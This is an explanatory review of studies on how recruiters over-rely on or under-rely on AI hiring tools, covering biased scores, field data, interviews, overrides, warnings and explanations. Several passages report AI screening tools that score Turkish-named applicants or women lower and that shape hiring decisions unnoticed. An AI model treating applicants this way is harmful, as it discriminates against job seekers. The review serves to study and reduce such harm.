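People may resist a biased tool better when its scores conflict with something they can see. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 German speakers to assess applicants for a manager job and a software developer job. For each job, participants saw eight short profiles of men, each with a score out of 100 that they could change with a slider. The software then presented two finalists. For half the participants, the scores reflected qualifications alone. For the other half, applicants with Turkish names and photos scored about 10 points less than equally qualified Germans and never became finalists.

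Participants with the biased tool changed the scores about 25% more than those with the fair one. On average, their changes went in the right direction, raising the Turkish applicants' scores and lowering the Germans'. But according to the published averages, these changes closed only about four points of the ten-point gap when compared with the changes made by the fair-tool group.

When asked directly, 41% of participants with the biased tool said it had favoured German applicants, but so did 12% of those with the fair tool, which suggests that some of the 41% were guessing. Participants who changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. They may have adjusted individual scores that didn't seem to match the applicants' qualifications without realising that the errors had a common cause. A recruiter who did the same at work would help some applicants but would have no reason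 to tell the employer that the tool discriminates.

Most of these participants had no experience in human resources, and nearly half were students. They also worked from short profiles designed to be easy to compare. A recruiter reading real CVs would find it harder to see that two applicants deserved the same score.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether reminding people of their own biases would help. Half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair words and pictures, here ones linked to race and social status, and some employers use such tests in unconscious-bias training. People who took it first selected candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job up to 13% more often. For well-paid jobs, for instance, they chose more Black and Hispanic candidates.

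This is weak evidence that the test protects people from biased AI. The test changed the overall pattern of choices across types of job (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was significant. That pattern also included decisions made without AI, and the researchers reported no significant change in how closely people followed the recommendations. People's scores on the test, which measured how strongly they associated race with status, didn't predict their decisions either.

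### Advice that fits a person's own prejudices

So far, biased advice has appeared to influence everyone in roughly the same way. But people may instead follow advice that fits their own stereotypes and question advice that doesn't, which is called selective adherence. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach took this idea from earlier experiments on assessing teachers, where participants showed no general tendency to follow an algorithm but were more likely to accept a negative prediction about someone from a negatively stereotyped minority.

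If recruiters behave like this, human review could make discrimination worse. Suppose a tool makes random errors that hurt Turkish and German applicants equally. If a prejudiced recruiter corrected only the errors that hurt Germans, the hiring process would discriminate against Turkish applicants even though the tool does not.

The evidence from hiring is thin. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach compared three measures of participants' attitudes towards Turkish people with how much they changed the scores for each of the two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was significant. Participants with warmer feelings towards Turkish people made somewhat more changes in the manager task, but the correlation was weak (0.16 in size). The researchers also counted all changes to all applicants' scores, upwards or downwards, so this result can't show whether prejudiced participants left the Turkish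 applicants' low scores alone. Participants who scored higher on one measure of prejudice were also less likely to notice the bias, though this explained only about 5% of the variation.

Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants went along with severe bias for well-paid jobs about 90% of the time, whether it favoured White or non-White candidates. Neither their implicit associations nor their stated beliefs about race and status predicted what they did. Those who called the recommendations unimportant even showed the reverse of selective adherence, resisting the stereotyped advice and accepting the rest.

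Selective adherence may still occur among recruiters who have stronger prejudices or more time to act on them. An overall rate of agreement with a tool would not reveal it, so *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends measuring whether reviewers defer to the tool more for some groups or types of job than for others.

### What happens in real recruitment

The best recent field evidence on biased recommendations is more encouraging than the experimental evidence. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list, ignore it, or search the database themselves, and they usually contacted 15 to 25 people.

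Kaya and Bogers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. If recruiters had contacted the candidates at the top of the list, the ratio would have been 0.70. Among the candidates they actually contacted from the list, it was 0.79. Among the additional candidates they found through their own searches after looking at the list, it was 0.88. For vacancies where they skipped the list, it was 0.81.

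Recruiters therefore didn't just pass on the software's skew towards men. They may not have been trying to correct it, since the search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender. Perhaps they disagreed with the software about who was suitable, and their choices happened to include more women.

The study can't show that seeing the recommendations made recruiters fairer, because they chose which vacancies to use the list for. They skipped it for 37% of vacancies, partly depending on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The ratios also compare the selected candidates with everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the job. A month of mostly electrician vacancies would therefore produce a low ratio even if the recruiters were perfectly fair. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the study doesn't show how often the software or the recruiters were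 wrong.

#### How recruiters describe their own control

At Jobindex, recruiters could see the list and choose to set it aside, but other kinds of AI influence are harder to notice. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the US in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. Participants overwhelmingly felt that they controlled hiring decisions and described AI as help with low-level tasks, but their accounts of their daily work often contradicted this.

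One recruiter called her company's screening tool a filter that saved her from wasting time, and said she didn't need to double-check who it removed. Another used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants, and said she could move those applicants on to an interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she had given the agent its instructions and remained responsible for the result.

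AI also shaped decisions that people made themselves. One recruitment director insisted that his company didn't use AI for real hiring decisions, but he had Gemini turn conversations with hiring managers into interview questions and scoring rubrics, which his team barely edited. They once used a rubric without noticing that its seventh item didn't belong. The interviewers hadn't asked the candidates about that item, but it affected the candidates' rankings. Other recruiters gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews. The full transcripts were available, but one recruiter said that people very rarely read them.

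Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring decisions. A manager may choose freely among three finalists after software has removed the other applicants, written the criteria and selected which of the finalists' answers to mention. The software may shape the manager's choice in these ways without making a recommendation that the manager could reject.

The interviews can't show how often this leads to bad decisions. A recruiter who relies on an accurate summary saves time without making a worse decision. The participants were a small group of volunteers who already used generative AI, and some set firm limits on it. One said she didn't trust it at all for screening. The study is most useful as a warning that recruiters who are asked whether they are in control may answer sincerely while thinking only of the final choice.

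### Why recruiters go along with a tool

Several mechanisms could explain why people follow bad recommendations. They often occur together, but they need different remedies, and researchers have tested some of them in hiring much better than others.

#### Saved effort

Recruiters may check a tool's recommendations less carefully when it is usually right, because reading applications is tiring and most checks won't change the decision. This explanation has the most direct experimental support in hiring, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application when they had a better tool. The interviews by Surati and colleagues suggest that relying on a tool can lead to more reliance. One participant compared reading CVs by hand to reading a book and said she wasn't going to do it. A junior recruiter worried that she might become unable to do her job without ChatGPT. Recruiters who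 stop practising may get worse at spotting the tool's mistakes, though these studies didn't measure whether their skills declined.

#### Anchoring on the tool's score

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given number and adjust it too little. A recruiter who would have given an applicant 80 out of 100 might see the tool's score of 60 and settle on 70. This can happen even when the recruiter has read the whole file and is not trying to save effort.

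In the experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, participants moved the sliders in the right direction but not far enough, which looks like anchoring. The researchers also suggest anchoring as a reason why participants changed fewer scores for the software developer's job, where they may have been less sure what good qualifications looked like. But participants might instead have assumed that the algorithm had information they didn't. Anchoring is plausible, but the experiment couldn't separate it from this other explanation without a group who scored the same applicants from scratch and perhaps another who knew that the starting scores were random.

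#### Candidates nobody opens

The previous two mechanisms affect how a recruiter judges an applicant, but a ranking or filter can also prevent the recruiter from judging the applicant at all. Suppose 60 of 400 applicants are suitable and the tool places 30 of them in its top 40. A recruiter who reads only those 40 files and judges each one correctly will reject the 10 unsuitable applicants but never see the other 30 suitable ones. The recruiter will also think the tool is better than it is, because three-quarters of the applicants they read about were suitable and they never opened the files of those it missed.

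The experiments in this section can't measure this effect because they showed participants every candidate, whether there were two, five or eight. The evidence comes from observing and interviewing recruiters. Recruiters at Jobindex saw the search entries of about 106 candidates per vacancy, opened about 24 CVs and contacted about 23 people. Recruiters can't open most of the CVs in a database of that size, and the figures show how much depends on the order in which software presents people. The figures don't show how many good candidates the recruiters missed.

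#### Shared responsibility

People may check less carefully if they think someone else will catch the mistakes or share the blame. When a recruiter passes an AI summary to a hiring manager, the recruiter might reasonably expect the manager to check it against the transcript, while the manager reasonably assumes the recruiter already has, so nobody checks it.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach raise the more troubling possibility that people who wouldn't discriminate openly might do so if an algorithm's score gave them a socially acceptable excuse. These studies don't directly test either idea, because none of the experiments varied who was accountable for the decision. In the interviews, the recruiter who moved applicants forward "almost blindly" fully accepted that she was responsible for the outcome, so a sense of responsibility doesn't guarantee that someone will check the recommendation.

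#### Time pressure

A recruiter may want to check a recommendation but not have time. Unlike someone who is saving effort, this recruiter might check willingly with a smaller workload. Wilson and colleagues allowed four minutes per decision to imitate the time pressure of real screening, but everyone had the same limit, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have made people more independent. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux list time constraints and workload among the factors that future research should examine.

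Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this might explain why the ratio of women to men varied from month to month, but they didn't test it. Surati and colleagues describe pressure both from employers, who set targets for using AI to raise productivity, and from applicants, who use AI to send out more applications. If employers give recruiters more vacancies to fill because a tool saves time, the recruiters may have no more time to check its recommendations than before.

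## When do recruiters trust a tool too little?

Recruiters who find time to check a tool's recommendations can still make hiring worse by overruling it when it is right. How much harm this does depends on how well the tool judges candidates compared with the recruiter. Research on personnel selection suggests that the recruiter often does worse, at least when the tool combines good information consistently.

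### Fixed rules and intuitive judgement

Suppose an employer has a test score, an interview rating and an employment history for each applicant. A manager could study all three and form an overall impression, or the employer could turn each into a number and add them up with the same weights for everyone. Psychologists call the first method "clinical" or "holistic" and the second "mechanical". Any fixed rule counts as mechanical, from a sum on paper to a statistical model.

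*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of 17 studies that had used both human judgement and fixed rules to assess workers or students. With one possible exception, the human judges had at least as much information as the rule. The rules predicted job performance more than 50% better, even when the judges were experts who knew the jobs and organisations. For example, if managers' impressions had a correlation of 0.30 with job performance, a rule using the same information would have a correlation above 0.45.

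The lens-model equation given earlier for people who judge tools also applies to managers who judge applicants, and it explains much of this gap. Suppose the available facts, weighted optimally, would correlate with job performance at 0.50. A manager's weights are fairly close to the optimal ones (0.8), but the manager applies them inconsistently (0.75), giving experience more weight for one applicant than for the next. The manager's impressions will then correlate with performance at 0.50 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.30. A formula that applied the manager's own average weights identically to every applicant would reach 0.40. Kuncel and colleagues call it one of the most striking findings in the field that a statistical model of an expert's past judgements consistently predicts better than the expert does.

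In the research that Kuncel and colleagues review, what managers noticed beyond the rule typically added too little, if anything, to make up for their inconsistency. They conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. An interviewer's ratings can therefore be valuable even if the employer would do better not to let the interviewer decide by feel.

This evidence supports some AI selection tools more than others. Kuncel and colleagues searched for studies only up to 2008, so they didn't cover language models that read CVs. Much of a fixed rule's advantage comes from treating the same facts the same way every time. A language model that gives the same CV different scores lacks that advantage, and even a perfectly consistent tool may combine facts that have little to do with the job.

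### When managers overrule a hiring test

A recruiter who sees a score but can overrule it falls between the two methods. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers in this position at 15 companies that hired people for the same low-skilled service job. They compare the unnamed job to data entry, call-centre work and marking standardised tests. Workers spent their first few weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days, so the companies badly wanted people who would stay.

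All 15 companies adopted an online test from the same vendor, with questions about technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and situations that might come up at work. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red rating. The companies encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. Because the companies introduced the test at different times in different locations, Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed in their jobs about 25% longer.

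They then counted "exceptions", in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool was not hired. A manager with few green applicants can make fewer exceptions, so they divided each count by the largest number possible in that pool. Suppose four green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. The yellow applicant got a job ahead of three greens, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made eight, the maximum, so the exception rate is 3/8, or about 38%. The average across all pools was 22%.

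Managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) was associated with 6% shorter stays, even among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools. This suggests that managers did not overrule the test only when they knew something it had missed, because then those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that a company whose managers seldom overruled the test (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers often did (the 90th).

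Managers who made exceptions may have had unusually weak green applicants to choose from. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at higher-rated applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who started work in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, but the researchers found no sign of this in the data on output per hour, which were available for about a quarter of hires.

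The study didn't randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test. Hoffman and colleagues also couldn't see who received job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly show an exception. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, but some false exceptions probably remain.

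The study also doesn't show that managers should never overrule a test. Managers who made many exceptions did worse than those who made few, but some of their exceptions may have been right, and the data don't show whether managers acted from prejudice or made honest mistakes. The jobs were also simple and involved no teamwork, and managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's knowledge may be more useful in skilled jobs.

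### Losing faith after a mistake

People may overrule a good tool because they have seen it fail. *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) summarises an influential 2015 paper on forecasting by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Most people in that research used an algorithm's forecasts rather than their own when they knew nothing about its performance, but became reluctant to use it once they found out that it was imperfect.

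Recruiters trust a tool too little when they abandon it over its mistakes even though the alternative makes just as many or more. A tool that is right 85% of the time will misjudge 15 in every 100 applicants. A recruiter who uses it for a week will see some of those mistakes, but recruiters rarely see a comparable record of their own.

The second paper, from 2018, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. An employer whose recruiters ignore a good score might therefore gain by letting them move it up or down by a few points. Small adjustments can't do much harm unless many applicants are close to the cut-off. The companies in *Discretion in Hiring* set no such limit, and their managers' choices could cancel much of the test's benefit.

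#### When the mistake is discrimination

The forecasting algorithms lost people's trust by being inaccurate, but a selection tool can also lose it by treating applicants unfairly. For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Langer, König and colleagues asked 121 people, nearly all psychology students, to imagine choosing trainees for an insurance company. In each of 12 rounds, either a human colleague or an automated system gave them a shortlist of six to eight applicants, with photos and brief profiles. Participants accepted or rejected the shortlist and rated their trust in its source from 1 to 7.

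In rounds five to eight, the shortlists were mostly men, although about half the applicants were women and diversity was one of the company's goals. Before round nine, participants read an apology saying the problem had been solved, and the shortlists stopped favouring men.

| | Human colleague | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the first round | Higher | Lower |
| Fall in trust during the biased rounds | Larger | Smaller |
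| Recovery after the apology | Larger | Smaller |
| Shortlists accepted, rounds 1–4 | 73% | 69% |
| Shortlists accepted, rounds 5–8 | 27% | 28% |
| Shortlists accepted, rounds 9–12 | 73% | 69% |

Based on earlier research on automation, Langer and colleagues predicted that the system would lose more trust than the human colleague, but the human lost more. One possible reason is that participants trusted the system less to begin with, so it had less trust to lose. They also initially thought the system was less able than the human but less biased. People may be quicker to suspect intentional discrimination when a human picks mostly men than when software does.

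These differences in trust hardly affected what participants did. Rejecting the biased shortlists was reasonable, so the low acceptance in rounds five to eight wasn't under-reliance. It would have been under-reliance if participants had kept rejecting the system's shortlists after the shortlists improved, but acceptance returned to its earlier level. The apology may not have caused this recovery, because every participant read it and the shortlists improved at the same time.

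Some participants had read at the start that the colleague or system might make errors. Among participants who used the system, those who had read this warning accepted 74% of shortlists after the apology, compared with 62% for those who hadn't. A warning about errors might therefore make people more willing to return to a tool after someone fixes it. The evidence is weak because only 60 participants used the system and the significance test appears to treat each person's four decisions as independent. Langer and colleagues also excluded 74 people who misremembered either who had advised them or whether they had read about possible errors, so the results describe unusually attentive participants.

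### Choosing to decide without the algorithm

Recruiters and employers can also avoid a tool by never letting it decide. Dargnies and colleagues studied this choice in an online experiment, published in its final journal form in January 2026. They gave 744 "workers" a reasoning test, a counting task and then a "job" that mixed the two. Another 754 people acted as managers. Each manager saw the gender and first two task scores of 20 pairs of workers, and chose the worker in each pair they expected to do better at the job. Managers earned £2 if their choice was correct in one randomly selected pair.

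Managers then decided whether to hand their choices over to an algorithm trained on at least 200 workers. Workers also decided whether the algorithm or a manager would choose between them and a rival. The algorithm picked the better worker in 67% of pairs and the managers in 56%, but the instructions didn't include the algorithm's success rate.

| What participants were told | Managers who chose the algorithm | Workers who chose the algorithm |
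|---|---|---|
| Basic description of the algorithm | 34% | 47% |
| Its exact formula | 32% | 51% |
| How many of their own choices were right | 50% | – |
| That it ignored gender | – | 59% |

Disclosing the formula made no significant difference to either group. The formula added 0.33 points for each correct answer in the reasoning test and 0.39 for each in the counting task, then deducted 0.35 if the worker was a man, because women in this sample did better at the job than men with the same scores. Dargnies and colleagues suggest that the formula may have looked too simple to work well, or that some participants didn't understand it. Participants also couldn't tell from the formula how well the algorithm worked.

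More workers chose the algorithm when it ignored gender, and the effect did not differ detectably between men and women. If workers cared only about their own chances, women should have preferred the version that used gender, because it favoured them. Dargnies and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for decisions that ignore gender.

Managers became more willing to delegate when they learned how many of their own choices had been right. The change was largest among those who had overestimated themselves most. The share of managers who made the better choice for their own earnings rose from 35% to 53%. Dargnies and colleagues conclude that overconfidence keeps managers from using algorithms, but this can't be the whole explanation, because managers thought on average that they had made 11.5 correct choices out of 20, and the true figure was 11.2. Even by their own estimate they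 were doing only slightly better than chance, so many of those who kept the decision must have thought the algorithm was no better, or wanted to decide for themselves.

These participants weren't professional recruiters, and the "job" was much easier to predict than real work. Dargnies and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the algorithm's advantage over people, but expect the effects of feedback and gender-blindness to be more general.

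#### Reasons other than doubts about accuracy

Someone who turns down an accurate algorithm may still have judged its accuracy correctly. In *Gender Representation and the Adoption of Hiring Algorithms*, MBA students and executives seldom recommended adopting algorithms that would have greatly improved most participants' results. They were half as likely to adopt an algorithm if it reduced the number of women hired, regardless of its effect on job performance. The researchers ruled out fear of breaking discrimination law as the reason. These participants may have understood how accurate the algorithm was but also cared about something else.

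Czernietzki, Westmattelmann and Foege (2026) analysed interviews with 15 recruiters in *AI no matter what?*. According to Hillbrand's summary of the study, *What shapes recruiters' attitude toward AI systems in personnel selection?*, the recruiters most favoured AI for standardised tasks and for supporting human decisions. They were more critical of using it for complex assessments or to automate the whole selection process. They valued its efficiency and consistency but worried about losing human judgement, about ethics, and about who would be accountable.

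This preference partly conflicts with the research on fixed rules. Complex assessments often require combining many facts about an applicant, which people do inconsistently and a good rule does well. But the recruiters may be right about a particular tool if it omits facts that matter or has never been tested on the job they are filling. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these views are, or whether people who hold them reject good recommendations.

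The recruiters also said their trust was based on transparency, but disclosing the formula changed little in the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues. The two findings may concern different kinds of transparency. According to Hillbrand, recruiters wanted to understand a system's limitations as well as how it produced its recommendations, and a formula alone doesn't show when the system is likely to be wrong.

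### When an override helps

Whether a recruiter should overrule a tool depends first on which of them is more accurate. Suppose a tool is right about 80% of the applicants it recommends rejecting. A recruiter who reads the same files without seeing the tool's advice is right 72% of the time, about as often as Dell'Acqua's recruiters were without a tool, and makes mistakes unrelated to the tool's. Of every 100 applicants the tool would reject, 20 are suitable. The recruiter would correctly approve about 14 of those, but would also approve about 22 of the 80 who are unsuitable. Only 39% of these overrides are correct, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the recruiter should follow the tool's advice.

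Under these assumptions, overriding the tool helps only when the recruiter is more accurate than the tool. Doubting the tool therefore does the least harm when it is no more accurate than the recruiter, which is the case Dell'Acqua's proof covers.

Private information can justify overriding the tool for a particular applicant. A recruiter might know, for example, that an unfamiliar foreign diploma is equivalent to the degree the tool requires. If such knowledge makes the recruiter right 95% of the time, they reinstate 19 of the 20 suitable applicants and only 4 of the 80 unsuitable ones, so 83% of the overrides are correct. The information has to be something the tool lacks, like the personality rating that only the human participants could see in the experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang. Fixed rules tend to beat hunches based on the facts the tool already has.

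The cost of each mistake matters as well. An override is worthwhile when:

chance that the tool is wrong > cost of a wrong override / (cost of a wrong override + cost of following wrong advice)

Suppose that losing a suitable applicant is as bad as holding four wasted interviews. When the tool recommends rejection, following wrong advice is then four times as bad as wrongly overriding the tool, so the recruiter should override it if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1/(1+4), or 20%. The recruiter who was right only 39% of the time should now override the tool and interview those applicants. When the tool recommends an interview, the harms are reversed, and the recruiter should reject the applicant only if the chance that the tool is wrong exceeds 80%.

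Early in the hiring process, recruiters have good reason to overrule the tool more readily when it rejects an applicant than when it recommends one. That reason is weaker if the number of interviews is fixed, because each applicant they reinstate takes someone else's place. It may disappear when the employer makes a job offer, since a bad hire costs far more than a wasted interview.

Whether overriding a tool or relying on it is the greater risk therefore depends on the tool an employer uses. Frequent overrides are probably the greater risk for a company whose test has been shown to predict how long people stay, like those Hoffman and colleagues studied. If a company has bought an untested CV scorer, it is at more risk from recruiters who follow the scores.

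Employers can check whether their recruiters trust a tool too little, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, because many already have the data. They could record whom the tool recommended and whom the recruiter chose, then compare people hired against its advice with other hires on how long they stayed and how well they worked. The comparison would cover only overrides that ended in a hire.

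## Which warnings, explanations and work procedures reduce over-reliance?

Recruiters who follow a tool too readily need to reject more of its wrong recommendations without rejecting many more of its right ones. Their employer could warn them about errors, explain each recommendation, have them assess applicants before seeing a score, or train them on the tool's mistakes. Researchers have tested some of these remedies in simulated hiring and others only in different kinds of work. They often measure whether people check the tool's recommendations more, but checking is worthwhile only if it leads to better choices.

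### Warning recruiters about errors

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two kinds of notice on 93 people. Of these, 90% were full-time students, mostly in psychology, and ten people had some experience of human resources. The participants played HR professionals and used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants to head a marketing department, then five of ten to manage a branch of a psychosocial facility. They had up to ten minutes for each position.

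The dashboard's opening page showed ratings for all ten applicants. Participants could click through to pages about each applicant's education, abilities and personality, and from there to a transcript of the applicant answering a chatbot's personality questions. The researchers planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these errors only on the pages about individual applicants.

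Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that AI had produced the ratings, that such systems might make errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. Another group read that EU data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

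| | No notice | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds spent on transcripts, second job | 15 | 32* | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Self-rated quality of decisions (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

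An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no notice. The error warning increased some kinds of checking, but the three groups did not differ detectably in how many suitable applicants they chose (p = 0.30 for the first job and 0.32 for the second).

Participants who had read the warning also rated their own decisions more highly. However, two of the four statements in that rating were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked. People who checked more would therefore rate themselves more highly even if they chose the same applicants.

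The warning may have had a benefit too small for this experiment to detect. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. The published averages imply that the warning's effect was between a loss of 0.1 suitable applicants and a gain of 0.7 on the first job, and between a loss of 0.5 and a gain of 0.3 on the second.

People who opened more detail pages chose better, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. But careful people may both read more and judge better, so these correlations don't show that extra reading would help everyone. Which pages people read also matters. On the second job, the warning significantly increased only the use of the chatbot transcripts, which could not reveal the planted errors. A warning that named a likely mistake, such as an unrecognised degree title, might have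 led people to the page where they could spot it.

#### Why the responsibility notice didn't help

People who read the responsibility notice agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for those with no notice), but they did not check it significantly more.

This was unexpected because flight-simulator research by Skitka and colleagues had found that people who were responsible for their overall performance checked automated advice more and made better decisions. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people may decide better when they have to answer for how they reach a decision than when they have to answer for the result. This explanation only partly fits the experiment, since the notice said there would be questions about participants' reasoning. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that people in any experiment expect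 to be evaluated, so even the group with no notice may have felt responsible.

An employer therefore can't assume that recruiters will check more closely once they know about their legal duties. Requiring recruiters to record which fact in the file supports each rejection would at least make them open the file, but this experiment didn't test such a rule.

#### A second analysis of the same participants

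Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, report that neither notice changed the relationship between how people searched for information and how well they chose. This appears to be a new analysis of the same experiment rather than a second, more negative test of warnings. The two papers share five authors and describe the same dashboard, jobs and planted errors. Both samples have 93 people, with the same average age and proportion of women.

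The results differ mainly because the papers address different questions. Kupfer and colleagues compared how much people checked with and without a warning. Malin and colleagues tested whether a given way of searching led to better choices among people who had read a notice than among those who hadn't. Suppose people open eight pages without a warning and 15 with one, and each extra page improves their choices by the same small amount in both groups. The warning has then increased checking without changing how much checking improves choices, so both papers could be right.

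Malin and colleagues also left out 31 of the 186 selections because the participant had not opened any applicant's page. All 31 contained errors. In the other 155, the share of suitable applicants was about five percentage points higher among people who had read the error warning, or roughly a quarter of an applicant out of five. This is weak evidence that the warning works, because the analysis treats two selections by one person as if they came from different people. It also excludes participants because of what they did after reading the notice, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

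The analysis is more useful on rankings. For the first job, 36 participants looked at the top-ranked applicant most and paid little attention to the bottom three. Participants who spread their attention evenly chose better. Malin and colleagues therefore suggest showing applicants in random order or as an unranked group of preferred candidates, but they didn't test either. A recruiter with 400 applications would still need a way to decide which files to open, so random order is more practical within a shortlist.

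### One overall score or several ratings

Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much detail the dashboard's opening page showed. Half the participants saw a single matching score, as a percentage, for each applicant. The others saw separate ratings out of five for education, abilities and personality.

People with the single score spent less time on the opening page than people with separate ratings (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job, and 63 compared with 106 for the second), perhaps because they had less to read. The two groups checked the other pages about as much and chose about equally well. People with the single score picked an average of 4.17 suitable applicants for the first job and 4.26 for the second, compared with 4.28 and 4.43 for people with separate ratings, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

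Kupfer and colleagues recommend that dashboards avoid single scores. That may be sensible for other reasons, but their experiment doesn't show that separate ratings lead to better choices. A recruiter can see from separate ratings that a tool has marked someone down for education, but still has to open the file to find out whether the tool overlooked a degree.

### Explaining the tool's recommendations

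An explanation might help recruiters notice an error without searching for it. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, tested this idea in five experiments with 1,403 people in total. Participants acted as recruiters for a car company that needed a head of quality management. They read 16 two-page CVs, half of them from suitable applicants, and judged each one against a fixed list of criteria. For participants who received advice, it was correct on about 75% of the CVs.

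The first two experiments compared advice labelled as coming from a colleague with advice labelled as coming from AI, without any explanations. One used students and the other used 242 HR employees with about three years' experience on average. The HR employees were right 68% of the time with no advice. Right advice raised this only to 71%, while wrong advice lowered it to 56%. The students' results were similar. Among the HR employees, the label made no detectable difference.

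The other three experiments tested explanations. All the participants were students, some of whom had worked in HR. In two of the experiments, a heatmap shaded the words in the CV that the AI had supposedly treated as important. Participants had 60 seconds for each CV in one of these and no time limit in the other. The last experiment used simpler bar charts, which showed how far the applicant met each criterion. A bar was green if the criterion was fully met and red otherwise.

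| Share of correct decisions | No advice | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds (328 students) | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Heatmap, no time limit (143 students) | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bar charts (320 students) | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

None of the explanations significantly improved decisions compared with advice alone, and no group was more accurate than the advice itself. When the advice was wrong, the odds of a correct decision were 26% higher with the first heatmap, 25% lower with the heatmap and no time limit, and 7% higher with the bar charts. All three differences could be due to chance.

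The bar charts made participants more confident when the advice was wrong, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the charts helped some people detect errors and overrule them more confidently. But participants were not right significantly more often, so an employer should not treat their confidence as a sign that the charts worked. In the first experiment, students rated the wrong advice they followed about as highly as the right advice they followed. Recruiters who over-rely on a tool may therefore be unable to report that they are doing so.

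#### Why a reason can persuade without revealing an error

Like any other trust cue, an explanation is informative only if it tends to look different when the tool is wrong. Suppose a tool is right 75% of the time, and gives a plausible reason for 95% of its right recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones. A plausible reason should then raise a recruiter's confidence in a recommendation only from 75% to 76%. A recruiter who becomes 90% confident has been persuaded by a reason that carries almost no information about whether the recommendation is right.

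An explanation can also be accurate and still hide a mistake. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, the dashboard marked one applicant down for having no degree. If it had given that reason, a recruiter who saw "Magister" on the CV could have spotted the error immediately. The dashboard also overrated an applicant who lacked an essential requirement. If it had explained that rating by listing the applicant's real strengths, every statement would have been true, but the recruiter would have had to notice that the explanation didn't mention the missing requirement.

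Similarly, a heatmap can show that the software gave weight to the words "quality management", but not whether the applicant ran a quality management department or took a two-day course in the subject. To find out, the recruiter has to read the sentence, which they could do without the heatmap.

#### Explanations that people can check

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* suggests that the value of an explanation depends on the task. Its participants were university students, not recruiters. The difficult questions mentioned earlier, on which seeing the AI's answers improved accuracy, were visual puzzles given to 27 students. Adding an explanation to the AI's answers raised the students' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%.

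Explanations helped much more in another experiment, where four groups of 20 students answered ten verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI was right on six of the questions. The table shows the results for three of the groups.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
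| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

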